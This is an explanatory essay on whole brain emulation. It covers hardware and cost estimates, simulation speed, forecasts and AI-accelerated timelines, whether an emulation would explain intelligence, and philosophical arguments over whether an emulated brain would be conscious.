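Event-driven programs solve the traffic problem, but the chips must still store the state of every synapse, even when it is idle. The survey's scenario leaves out long-term plasticity, so the emulation's synaptic weights would stay fixed. Adding plasticity roughly doubles the data per synapse, and the memo puts the total at 3 to 5 petabytes (a petabyte is 10¹⁵ bytes). An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the data would fill 37,500 to 62,500 chips.

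### How the estimate falls to 20,000 chips

The memo's central estimate of 20,000 H100s depends on compressing the data, because that many chips hold only 1.6 petabytes. Storing many of the values with fewer digits reduces the data from 5 petabytes to about 3.5. Deleting a large share of the weakest synapses, known as pruning, reduces it to about 2, which the author rounds to 20,000 chips. Without pruning, the memo's figure is 40,000. The main text mentions pruning as a possible further saving, but the central estimate already includes it. Nobody has tested whether a detailed brain model still behaves correctly after pruning on this scale.

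Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the memo's appendices, which contain these calculations. The multiplications are easy to check and are correct, but the inputs are less certain. The figure of 100 operations per spike comes from listing the steps in the calculation, not from a published measurement, and the benchmarks behind the overhead estimates used single chips rather than thousands working together.

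Schons also estimates that a human model would need 20,000 chips, but this only weakly supports the memo's estimate. He starts from about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, so each chip would have to perform about 500 × 10¹² FLOP/s, more than seven times the speed assumed in the memo.

Renting an H100 typically costs $2 an hour, so the 20,000 chips for one emulation would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. According to the memo's forecast, the world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, and 1% of them could run 20 emulations.

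Newer chips have more memory, so fewer are needed. Zanichelli and colleagues mention a chip with 288 gigabytes of fast memory, and about 12,000 of these could hold 3.5 petabytes without any pruning. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, already has 5.4 petabytes of memory. Its peak speed of 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s is also well above the 6 × 10¹⁷ or so that the memo's event-driven model needs, though a real program would run at much less than the peak.

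These figures cover only the resources needed to run a finished model. Modellers first have to fit its parameters to recordings, and Zanichelli and colleagues decline to estimate the resources needed for that because they vary so much with the model and the data.

### How fast an emulation could run

Each step of the simulation covers 100 microseconds of brain time, and the chips have to finish one step before they start the next. To run in real time, they have to finish each step within 100 microseconds. With 20,000 chips, each handles 4.3 million neurons and, by the memo's calculation, needs about 11 microseconds to update them.

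| Speed | Time available per step | What happens with 20,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Real time | 100 microseconds | 89 left for synapses and messages |
| 5 times | 20 microseconds | 9 left |
| 10 times | 10 microseconds | Too short for the neurons alone |
| 100 times | 1 microsecond | About one message to another chip and back |

The memo therefore puts the limit at about five times human speed. More chips would raise the limit somewhat, since 40,000 could update the neurons in about 6 microseconds, but they would double the hourly price. No number of chips could reach 100 times human speed, because the messages alone would use up the whole time step.

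### Doing what a brain does with fewer operations

A much lower figure, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, often appears in discussions of AI. It is the central estimate in Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Carlsmith estimated how much computing would be enough to match the brain's performance on tasks. His methods included adding up the computing needed to model the brain's signalling mechanisms, scaling up from the computing needed to do the work of the retina, and applying physical limits on the energy needed to erase information.

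The estimate is 14,000 times lower than the 1.4 × 10¹⁹ for the detailed model, but the two don't conflict. A program that recognises faces as well as a person does can use any method and skip whatever the brain does for other reasons, while an emulation has to reproduce the brain's own method, including parts a programmer would consider wasteful. A single H100 can reach about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on its tensor cores, but that does not mean it could run a human brain emulation.

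According to the memo, developers might narrow the gap by distillation, training a smaller network to imitate the emulation. That might work for imitating the next few seconds of a person's behaviour. But to learn how the person's beliefs change over years, the smaller network might need examples from years of emulated life, and the result might be only a simulation, like the diary model.

### The largest simulations so far

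In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons, the standard estimate for a human brain, on 14,000 graphics chips. According to Schons's essay for Asimov Press, the model ran at 1/120 of real time, so simulating about five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. The chips spent much of that time waiting for messages from one another.

The team had no human connectome, so they inferred the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain. The scan was far too coarse to show individual neurons. They also gave each neuron 600 synapses on average, which Schons says is five to ten times too few. The simulation shows that engineers can coordinate a network with as many neurons as a human brain across thousands of chips. But it provides almost no evidence about whether the network works like the author's brain, because hardly any of its connections are copies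 of his.

The run also casts doubt on the memo's speed estimate. To reach five times real time, engineers would have to run the simulation 600 times as fast as the Fudan team did, while simulating more detailed neurons and more than three times as many synapses. Better chips and event-driven programs could provide much of that speedup, but nobody has demonstrated them together at this scale.

In 2025 another team simulated a mouse's cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. Like the builders of smaller mouse models, the team had to infer much of the wiring. Such a simulation can still help researchers study how activity spreads through a large network.

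Specialised chips can also run large networks. Zanichelli and colleagues describe Hala Point, an event-driven system at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, which can hold 1.15 billion neurons, about 16 times as many as a mouse has. But it can hold only 128 billion synapses, or about 110 per neuron. A human brain has about 1,300 times as many synapses. Neuron counts therefore make such machines seem closer to a human brain than they are.

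### Forecasts

Forecasts of emulation differ in what they count as success. In 2014 Sandberg built a statistical model of when, if ever, human brain emulation would become feasible. *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, quotes the result as a 10% chance before 2040 and a 50% chance before 2059.

Hanson mainly objects to Sandberg's assumption that the cost of computing would soon reach a floor. In the model, costs approach that floor by about 2040. The assumption matters because a project too expensive at the floor would never become affordable, while steadily falling costs would eventually make any fixed amount of computing affordable.

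Schons gave his forecasts in January 2026 and called the ones for mice and humans optimistic. Eon Systems, the company behind the embodied fly, plans to emulate a mouse within two years.

| Forecast | What would be achieved | When | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, 2014 | Human emulation | 50% by 2059 (25% by 2047, 75% by 2074) | If it ever arrives |
| Schons, 2026 | Accurate model of a brain with under a million neurons | 3 to 8 years | Probably about $100 million |
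| Schons, 2026 | First convincing mouse model | 2030s | Success with a smaller brain, about $1 billion |
| Schons, 2026 | First human model | Late 2040s | The same, and tens of billions of dollars |
| Eon Systems | Mouse emulation | Within two years | Company plan |

Schons says a mouse emulation could easily take ten years longer than he projects, and a human one 20 to 50 years longer, possibly as late as the end of the century. Costs could be ten times higher. His budget of tens of billions of dollars for a complete human emulation also looks low, since he estimates that a first human connectome would cost about $100 billion at today's prices for microscopes and storage. The budget is possible only if those prices fall a long way.

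Schons is forecasting a generic human brain, built from many people's data, rather than a copy of someone with their memories and personality. According to the memo, he also seems to have a frozen-weight model in mind. His essay doesn't quite support that reading, because it lists changes in wiring among the things any viable emulation must include. Either way, a forecast for a generic model is little guide to when anyone could be "uploaded".

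Eon's plan is hard to reconcile with the state of mouse research. Schons reports that the US National Institutes of Health programme aims only to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse connectome in place by 2033. Eon could meet its deadline by building a mouse-sized network with inferred connections and attaching it to a virtual body, but Zanichelli and colleagues do not count smaller models of this kind as even minimal emulations.

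### How much could AI speed up the work?

AI has already sped up parts of the work, most clearly the tracing of neurons. Schons expects "extraordinary acceleration in some places" but doubts that a project with dozens of interdependent steps will speed up as much overall. If chemistry and animal experiments take up half of a project's time, an AI that finished everything else instantly would only double the project's speed. Specialised equipment would still be expensive, and some laboratory skills take years of hands-on practice.

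*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* takes the extreme case, in which a superintelligent AI arrives tomorrow. Its author assumes that proofreading becomes free and that the AI designs every experiment well. The physical steps would still take time:

- **Learning rules (3–12 months).** Laboratories grow human neurons from stem cells, stimulate them and measure how they change. The neurons need one to three months to mature, and the work takes at least two batches, one to find the rules and one to check them.
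- **A test on mice (2–4 months).** Researchers scan at least one mouse brain, emulate it and compare its behaviour with the animal's.
- **The human scan (2–4 months).** Preparing the tissue chemically takes several weeks, however many machines are available.

The steps have to happen largely in this order, because a mouse emulation needs the learning rules and nobody should destroy a human brain with an untested method. Together, they take 7 to 20 months. The author gives about six months as a very optimistic minimum and thinks the work could easily take more than a year.

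The schedule for the scan is demanding. Scanning a human brain in three months would take about 64,000 fast expansion microscopes of a kind nobody has built yet, four times as many as a one-year scan would need. The world produces a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. The author assumes that factories could build the new ones while other teams work out the learning rules, and that the equipment would cost around $10 billion in all. Any delay in designing the microscope would lengthen the schedule.

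The time needed to work out the learning rules depends on how many measurements it takes, which nobody knows. No one has yet worked out the full rules for even one type of neuron. If neurons of the same type follow the same simple rules, a million measurements might be enough. If the rules depend heavily on context, it could take a hundred million or more. The memo estimates that a million measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion.

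A superintelligent AI might avoid most of these experiments by simulating the molecules inside synapses. Such simulations are currently extremely slow. One recent simulation took about 2,400 hours of processor time to cover ten seconds of activity in a single dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a neuron that receives a synapse. According to the memo, a simulation costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a physical measurement, although it yields more information. An AI could speed up simulation by finding much better algorithms, but it couldn't make real neurons mature much faster. Researchers would still want to check the answer against at least one batch of real neurons, so they would still have to wait some months.

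The author also doubts that a superintelligence could avoid slicing the brain. The information that makes a brain individual is spread through 1.2 litres of tissue in features about 15 nanometres across, and no known signal could carry petabytes of it out of a living head without harming the tissue. This is a reasonable argument from known physics, though the author admits not having searched hard for alternatives. It is weaker than the argument from the growth of neurons because it depends on nobody ever thinking of a better method.

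Testing may limit how much further the schedule can shrink. Errors in the learning rules build up slowly, so they might take weeks or months to show in an emulated mouse. Researchers could run the emulation at several times normal speed, but they would have to compare it with living mice, which learn and age at the usual rate. A careful team might then repeat the process on monkeys before scanning a person, and each extra species would add months.

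## Would copying a brain explain how intelligence works?

Copying a brain would make explanations of intelligence much easier to test, but it would not provide an explanation by itself. People promote emulation because it might succeed without a theory of the brain and also because it might supply one, though these reasons are in some tension. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* lists reverse-engineering evolution's solutions to hard computational problems among the uses of emulations. But if modellers can build a working copy without knowing how the brain solves a problem, they may still not know once the copy is running.

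### What a copy would allow

A physiologist with an accurate emulation could read the voltage of every neuron and the strength of every synapse at every step. She could also save the brain's whole state and restart from it, whereas a living animal is never in exactly the same state twice, because it tires, learns and gets hungry. With the same random numbers, every run from a saved state gives the same result, so if she changes one synapse and the result differs, that change caused the difference.

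A researcher could silence a neuron in an emulated brain, see what happens and then restore it, whereas surgeons cannot reverse a lesion in living tissue. She could also reroute connections, or run thousands of copies of the brain, each with one difference.

Simulations of small circuits already let researchers compare wiring patterns that they could not swap between living animals. In *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020) simulated the circuits that fruit flies and locusts use to track which way they are facing. The two circuits have a similar layout but different connections, and both worked in simulation. The fly's pattern of inhibition let its circuit respond faster to turns, while extra feedback connections helped the locust's circuit tolerate noise.

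The result of an experiment on a copied brain is only a prediction about the animal, and its accuracy depends on how accurate the copy is. Researchers still have to test the important predictions in living tissue.

### The microprocessor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested whether complete access to a system leads to understanding. It used a chip that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 from the Apple I and early Atari consoles. Another group had dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the wiring, much as connectome mappers do. The resulting map has 3,510 transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. Engineers know exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs, so a simulation built from the map could run the original games, making it the kind of copy that brain modellers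 hope for.

Jonas and Kording treated *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as three behaviours of the chip, simulated ten seconds of each, and then applied standard neuroscience methods. They already knew how the chip works, so they could recognise a good answer. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next. An instruction might be to add two numbers held in small stores called registers. The circuit that adds them consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

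First they disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, 186 stopped only one, and 1,565 made no difference. (The published counts add up to one more than the chip's total.) Each of the 186 does some simple job, such as part of an addition, that only one game happened to need as it started up. A neuroscientist who found the same pattern in a brain might wrongly conclude that some of these transistors were specific to *Donkey Kong*.

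The other methods also gave results that resembled findings about brains.

| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
| Comparing each transistor's switching with screen brightness | A few transistors strongly "tuned" to brightness | The tuned examples do not directly control brightness |
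| Averaging activity across each region | Rhythms much like brain waves | The rhythms are by-products |
| Inferring which regions influence which | Some true links, but one missing in *Pitfall* | The missing link exists |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | Both signals are real, but they explain little about how the chip computes |

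Several of these findings are true, but none reveals the cycle in which the chip fetches, decodes and carries out instructions. Jonas and Kording suggest some reasons. A game uses many of the chip's functions at once, so a lesion doesn't isolate any of them. Lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single sum. They also started without a theory, whereas someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. Finally, they did not look for a hierarchy of parts within parts.

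A brain differs from a chip in many ways, as Jonas and Kording acknowledge. It is noisier and more redundant, and nobody designed it. Their experiment also left out one of the main advantages of a copy. They could have written simple programs to isolate one function of the chip, but they used only the games because neuroscientists cannot control a living brain that precisely. Neuroscientists could do so with an emulation, at least for a small circuit, by cutting it out of the model and setting all its inputs. The study is therefore a strong argument against collecting data and hoping that standard analyses will explain it, but a weaker one against experimenting on a copy. Kording and the neuroscientist Edward Boyden later wrote the essay in The Transmitter that calls for a whole-worm model.

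### Explaining how a brain learns

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that a programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code. After training, the network has millions of connection strengths, or weights, and nobody can tell from reading them how it distinguishes a cat from a dog. People do understand the code, which sets out the network's architecture, the objective that training improves and the rule for changing the weights. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that brains are similar, and that neuroscientists should ask how the brain learns to work before asking how it works.

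The argument depends on how briefly a skill can be described. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules cannot lose. Nobody has found a short list of rules for playing Go at the highest level. Everyday knowledge is also hard to compress because so much of it is separate facts. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and no general principle would produce those facts.

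The instructions for building a brain have to be much shorter than a list of its connections. Lillicrap and Kording put the upper limit on the information in human DNA at 6 billion bits. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, or some 28,000 for every bit, so the genome cannot specify each one. It must encode general rules for growth and learning, and experience and chance determine the details.

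If this is right, a frozen-weight emulation copies the part of the brain that is hardest to explain and leaves out the part that might have a simple explanation. An emulation that could learn would be far more informative, because researchers could raise copies in different simulated surroundings, or alter the learning rule, and see which abilities develop. But building one would require a good learning rule, which is one of the main things modellers lack.

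Many neuroscientists hope for a description of the brain at a level between the learning rule and the individual synapses. Physicists have such a description for gases, and can predict how a gas will behave from its temperature and pressure without following its atoms. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that complex skills can be described this way, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, while each neuron may be unique and carry effects of early life experience.

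Knowing the learning rule may also give only partial understanding, because it explains how an ability arose but not what the network does when it uses that ability. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) considers artificial networks for which researchers know the wiring, the dynamics, the learning rule and every training example, and still leaves open what it would mean to understand them.

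Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge that real brains might be easier to describe than artificial networks, for instance if brains divide more neatly into modules. They also accept that good models exist for simple tasks, such as the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head turns. The best reply to the microprocessor study comes from research on a similarly simple task.

### The fly's compass

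Decades before anyone found the wiring behind the fly's head-direction bump, theorists had described a system, called a ring attractor, that could produce one. Each neuron stands for a direction, excites neurons with similar directions and inhibits the rest, so activity settles into a single bump that sustains itself. To move the bump when the animal turns, some theorists added two more sets of neurons, which receive the bump's signal and send it back shifted to one side or the other.

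Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues recognised this arrangement in the shapes of the fly's neurons (*Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, 2017). Compass neurons carry the bump's signal from a doughnut-shaped region to a region called the bridge. Neurons called P-ENs carry signals back to the doughnut, but their fibres end slightly to one side of where the signal started. Fibres from the left half of the bridge are shifted clockwise, and those from the right half counterclockwise. If a left turn excites the left half more strongly, the returning signals should pull the bump clockwise, and a right turn should do the opposite.

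This account made predictions that the team could test in living flies and dissected brains:

- **The two halves should respond to opposite turns.** In ten flies walking on a ball in darkness, the difference in activity between the two groups of P-ENs followed the fly's turning speed, with an average correlation of 0.65.
- **P-ENs and compass neurons should excite each other.** Stimulating P-ENs with light reliably activated the compass neurons. The reverse connection was less clear, since weak stimulation of the compass neurons sometimes excited the P-ENs, sometimes inhibited them and sometimes did nothing.
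- **In the doughnut, the P-ENs' bump should run ahead during turns.** It did, by about 21 degrees in the fastest turns. When the team swapped the fluorescent indicators between the two cell types, the P-ENs were still ahead, but their lead no longer grew significantly with speed.

The team also blocked the P-ENs' output and found that the compass neurons' activity depended on it. Contrary to the simple version of the theory, the P-ENs' activity in the bridge lagged behind that of the compass neurons, perhaps just because neurons take time to respond.

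Later work strengthened the account. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, based on electron microscopy, describes two types of P-EN. Both connect to the compass neurons in loops with the clockwise and counterclockwise shifts. In *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, experimenters briefly stimulated one type to make the bump jump. The fly typically turned to compensate, and in 40% of trials the turn brought the bump back to where it had been. This is good evidence that the fly uses the bump to steer.

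This is the kind of explanation that Jonas and Kording failed to get from the chip. It identifies what the circuit computes, how it does so and which cells do each part, and it correctly predicts what happens when someone interferes with the circuit. But the researchers had advantages that they won't have for most of the brain. The circuit is small, it tracks a single quantity that anyone can measure from outside, and its compass neurons are physically arranged in a ring. Most importantly, the researchers already had the theory of ring attractors, which helped them in the way that knowing about adders would have helped someone studying the chip.

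The wiring also led theorists to correct the theory. They had assumed that a ring needs a large number of neurons, because in a small one the bump should drift towards a few favoured positions. The fly's ring has far fewer distinct directions than that, yet Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, saw no sign of such drift in several flies. They then worked out how a small ring could avoid it. In their model, the connection between neurons j and k, which prefer the directions θ_j and θ_k, has the strength

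W_jk = J_I + J_E·cos(θ_j − θ_k)

J_I sets the overall inhibition and J_E sets how strongly neurons with similar directions excite each other. For a ring of N neurons, N − 3 values of J_E let the bump rest at any angle. With six neurons, these values are 12, 4 and 2.4. At values in between, the bump slides towards favoured positions. A small ring needs precise tuning and is more sensitive to noise than a large one. The fly gave theorists a reason to work this out, though they could have derived it without studying one.

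The researchers did all this with anatomy, recordings and models small enough to analyse on paper, without emulating the whole fly. A whole-brain emulation would be more useful for checking whether an explanation still holds when the circuit is connected to the rest of the brain, and for finding circuits that nobody has a theory of yet.

### Digital twins

Other researchers train an artificial network to predict what neurons will do, without copying the wiring, and call the result a digital twin. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest effort so far, which recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice as they watched videos.

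The team trained a shared "core", a network that turns video into a set of visual features, on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight of the mice. Other parts of the model account for where the mouse is looking, how wide its pupils are and whether it is running. A final part predicts each neuron's activity by combining the core's features at one point in the image. To model a new mouse, they kept the core fixed and trained only the other parts.

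The shared core reduced how much recording each new mouse needed. The team measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and actual responses, adjusted for noise in the recordings so that a perfect model would score 1. With the shared core, less than 30 minutes of data was enough to score above 0.65 in every mouse, while models trained on one mouse alone needed over an hour.

The twins also predicted responses to images unlike any in their training, such as moving dots and drifting stripes. In three new mice, Wang and colleagues found the angle of edge or stripe that each neuron responded to most, and compared it with the angle for the neuron's twin. Among the 11% of neurons most selective for angle, the two typically differed by only 4 degrees.

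More surprisingly, the model contained information about anatomy, which had played no part in its training. The team applied it to the mouse whose cortex the MICrONS project later mapped. Each neuron's link to the core consists of 512 numbers. From these, the team could identify the neuron's anatomical type, out of 11, 32% of the time, against 9% by chance, and its visual area 68% of the time, against 25%. A companion study found that the same numbers help predict which neurons connect, even after accounting for how close the neurons are to each other.

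Digital twins predict what a mouse's visual neurons will do much better than any model built from wiring. They also keep working after the animal is dead, so researchers can test new images on the twin after slicing the brain. But a twin is a simulation, not an emulation, so researchers cannot silence a given type of inhibitory neuron in it and see what changes.

Wang and colleagues' model covers excitatory neurons in part of the visual system while the mouse watches passively. It doesn't explain how the circuit produces a neuron's preferences, why evolution or experience produced those preferences, or how the mouse uses them to make decisions. Researchers have answered at least the first and last of these questions for the fly's compass. A digital twin like this model could help them do the same for the mouse, because they can test ideas on it quickly and take only the best ones to living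 animals, but they still have to come up with the ideas.

### What present AI implies

Engineers did not need a connectome or recordings of neurons to build programs that beat Go champions and write fluent prose. They did borrow from neuroscience. For example, early studies of the visual cortex partly inspired the design of image-recognition networks. But nobody understood the brain first, so building highly capable AI cannot require understanding it.

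Brains probably use methods that engineers have not yet found. For example, children learn to speak from far fewer words than a language model needs. Studying an emulation might show how they do this, although engineers might also reach the same efficiency without one.

Current AI also provides a test case for understanding an emulated brain. Researchers can already read every variable in a language model, repeat its training and alter any part of the model. Yet *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the study of these models' inner workings as "pre-paradigmatic", with many intriguing results but little agreement on how they fit together. This supports Jonas and Kording's warning, because the obstacle cannot be a lack of data.

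The same work also gives some grounds for optimism. In a phenomenon called grokking, a network first seems only to memorise its training examples, then suddenly starts to get new ones right. As it does so, it usually becomes simpler by measures of its internal complexity, as if it had replaced a long list of answers with a method. When learning produces a compact method, researchers can hope to find and describe it. Nobody knows how much of human thought relies on compact methods and how much relies on many separate facts, such as what people know about balloons.

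## Would an emulated brain be conscious, and what would be owed to it?

A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. There is something it is like to have a headache or see a red shirt, and presumably nothing it is like to be a stone. Philosophers use the word qualia for felt qualities such as the redness of the shirt. An accurate emulation of a person would complain of headaches as the person does, because it would reproduce the processes that lead to the complaint. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about whether the emulation would feel any pain. The answer matters to people who hope to survive as emulations, and to researchers who might make emulations suffer.

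### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The best-known argument that an emulation would be conscious is in the philosopher David Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). He defends the principle that two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same kind of experiences. A system's functional organisation consists of its components, the states each can be in, and how each component's next state depends on the others and on outside input. It is fine-grained if it includes enough detail to determine how the system would behave in any situation. The 2008 roadmap defines an emulation in similar terms, so if the principle is true, a sufficiently detailed emulation of a conscious brain is conscious.

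His first argument, called fading qualia, starts by assuming the opposite:

1. Suppose a silicon copy of a man's brain has the same organisation but no experience.
2. Surgeons could turn the man into the copy by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that responds to every input just as the neuron did. His organisation and behaviour would never change.
3. Somewhere along the way, his experience must either vanish suddenly or fade.
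4. A sudden loss is implausible. Swapping one neuron for a chip and back would switch a whole field of experience off and on, and no known law of nature has a jump like that.
5. If experience fades, a patient halfway through, whom Chalmers calls Joe, has faint experiences but insists they are vivid. At a basketball game Joe sees tepid pink and hears a distant rumble, yet he exclaims at the bright red uniforms and complains about the noise.
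6. It is implausible that a rational, attentive person could be so wrong about his own experience. So experience probably doesn't fade, and the silicon copy is conscious after all.

Chalmers extends this to something like an ordinary computer. He imagines tiny people doing the neurons' jobs, then gradually taking on more neurons each and keeping written records of each neuron's state, until one person does all the work. A processor that updates millions of model neurons in turn does much the same thing.

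The first argument leaves open whether the copy sees blue where the man sees red. In his second argument, dancing qualia, Chalmers supposes that it does. If surgeons replace the brain in ten stages, at least one stage must change the experience noticeably, because ten unnoticeable changes could not add up to the difference between red and blue. The surgeons then install a silicon version of that tenth beside the original, with a switch between them. Each flip of the switch while the man looks at an apple turns his experience from red to blue or back, but he notices nothing because his organisation is the same in both positions.

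In 1995 Chalmers thought this second scenario was even harder to believe than Joe's. According to Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025), Chalmers now regards fading qualia as the stronger argument.

The switch also can't connect circuits that run at different speeds, so the second argument doesn't directly rule out that speed affects experience. Emulations may run much faster or slower than brains. Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary if speed mattered when nothing else about the hardware did.

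### Could someone be that wrong about their own experience?

Critics mostly reject the premise that a rational, attentive person cannot be badly mistaken about their current experience. In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2010) considers a case in which the front of the brain receives exactly the same input before and after the switch. He finds it "not at all absurd" that introspection would then miss a real change in experience.

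Mogensen reports that another philosopher, Ned Block, thinks the processes Joe uses to examine his own experience are misfiring. Chalmers counts them as healthy because they are organised like the original man's, but Block replies that this assumes only organisation matters, which is the question at issue. People with a condition called Anton syndrome are blind but insist they can see. Chalmers doesn't treat them as comparable cases because, unlike Joe, they have impaired reasoning.

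Block's reply is hard to answer, because all the evidence that people judge their own experiences well comes from brains made of ordinary tissue.

Mogensen offers a way to accept the premise but resist the conclusion. Suppose consciousness is a kind of brain activity, as water is a kind of molecule in liquid form. As chips replace Joe's brain cells, it gradually becomes unclear whether what is in his skull is still a brain. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose metal is gradually replaced with gold. Halfway through, there may be no fact about whether it is a bronze statue of Aristotle, but it never becomes a bronze statue of anyone else. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether Joe still has the original vivid experience, but he never has a dull one that he mistakes for it.

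This requires borderline cases of consciousness, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to accept. It also requires that Joe cannot lose one part of his experience while keeping the rest. If surgeons replaced only his visual neurons, one might expect him to keep his hearing and lose his sight without noticing, which would bring back the original problem. Mogensen has to say that the remaining activity is conscious only as part of a brain-wide pattern. He aims to show that the argument can fail, not to prove that silicon cannot be conscious.

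### Simulating a mind and having one

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines a man in a room who knows no Chinese but follows English instructions for manipulating Chinese symbols. His answers are so good that people outside take him for a Chinese speaker. The man still understands no Chinese, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. Searle also considers a program that reproduces the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. The man could run it by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection per synapse, and Searle argues that there would still be no understanding. He thinks a machine would need causal powers equal to the brain's to understand, and that no program can supply these by itself.

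An emulation reproduces a brain's internal causes, but Searle would still call it a simulation, because numbers in memory stand in for the physical causes. Defenders of this view often say that a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. A commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* replies that a simulated calculator really does add. The dispute is then about whether consciousness is more like wetness or more like addition, and neither example settles that. Searle's example of a brain simulated with water pipes is not decisive either. It would be surprising if the pipes produced experience, but, as Chalmers points out, it is also surprising that a mass of neurons does.

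In Searle's later account of gradual replacement, the patient finds himself going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers replies that the patient could not form the horrified belief that he is going blind, because a new belief would require some change in how his brain works, and the chips have kept everything working as before.

Integrated information theory gives a different reason for doubt. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed it in 2004, and Christof Koch is another leading defender. On this theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts physically affect one another as a single whole. Φ (phi) measures how much of the system's power over its own past and future states would be lost if it were divided at its weakest point. Two neurons that excite each other have some Φ, because cutting either connection changes what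 the pair can do.

A computer emulating those two neurons stores their voltages as two numbers. Neither number acts on the other. A processor reads both, calculates new values and writes them back, so Φ depends on the physical structure of the processor. In 2015 Tononi and Koch concluded that a digital computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain would experience next to nothing. The same emulation could be conscious on a machine with a separate physical circuit for each neuron, connected as in the brain.

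Supporters of the theory can therefore accept that a brain of individually wired chips is conscious. They disagree with Chalmers about what happens when one worker takes over many neurons' jobs, and must then accept that experience can disappear while behaviour and judgement stay the same. Another awkward result, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014, is that some simple grids of logic gates that do nothing intelligent would have more Φ than a brain. Tononi accepted this.

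In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on current trajectories but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more brain-like or life-like. An emulation is a difficult case for this view because it would be far more brain-like than a language model but no more alive. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a critical commentary, describes him as open to consciousness in AI systems that are "in some relevant sense alive".

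Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, which introduces an interview with Seth, gives the example of neurons that interact with metabolism. A complete brain simulation would have to include metabolism too. Modellers could add it as another set of variables, which would be enough if metabolism matters only through its effects on signalling, but not if a system has to be alive to be conscious. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things, in which case some machines could have them.

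### Chemistry and motivation

Mandelbaum (2022) argues in *Everything and More* that the prospects for emulation depend on which theory of consciousness is right. Two of the main theories favour it. On the higher-order thought theory, a mental state is conscious when the mind has a thought about that state. On the global workspace theory, a state is conscious when it is available to many processes at once, such as speech and reasoning. Both describe what a state does, so silicon could in principle meet their conditions. On a third theory, the biological theory, consciousness requires the brain's own kind of hardware.

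Block supports the biological theory with an experiment in which people briefly see twelve letters in three rows of four. When cued afterwards to report one row, they can name three or four of its letters, whichever row it is. Without a cue, they can still name only three or four letters in total. Block infers that they experienced all twelve, and therefore that experience is richer than what is available for report. Other researchers dispute this. Even if Block is right, the result counts against equating consciousness with availability for report, but doesn't show that consciousness needs living cells. An emulation would also reproduce the unreported visual activity.

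Mandelbaum next argues that a connectome leaves out neuromodulators and hormones, which plainly affect mood and motivation. He concludes that supporters must either accept the biological theory or look for the mind's organisation below the level of the neuron, perhaps far below. This is a good objection to the view that wiring is enough, but a weaker one to the roadmap, whose preferred levels already included chemical concentrations inside cells. Adding chemistry makes an emulation harder to build, though it doesn't necessarily require copying every molecule.

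He also suggests that uploads without feelings might have no desires, and so would do nothing. But a person's muscles move because neurons fire, and an accurate emulation would reproduce that firing whether or not it felt anything, so an emulation that did nothing would be inaccurate. *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog, accepts two of Mandelbaum's main claims as true but long known, and rejects a third as false.

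### What an emulation could settle

The theories give different answers about an accurate emulation on an ordinary computer.

| View | Would it be conscious? | What matters |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational invariance (Chalmers) | Yes | Fine-grained functional organisation |
| Higher-order thought | Yes | Thoughts about one's own mental states |
| Global workspace | Yes | Availability to many processes |
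| Integrated information | Hardly at all | The machine's physical causal structure |
| Searle | Not through its program alone | The brain's causal powers |
| Biological naturalism (Seth) | Probably not | Being a living organism |

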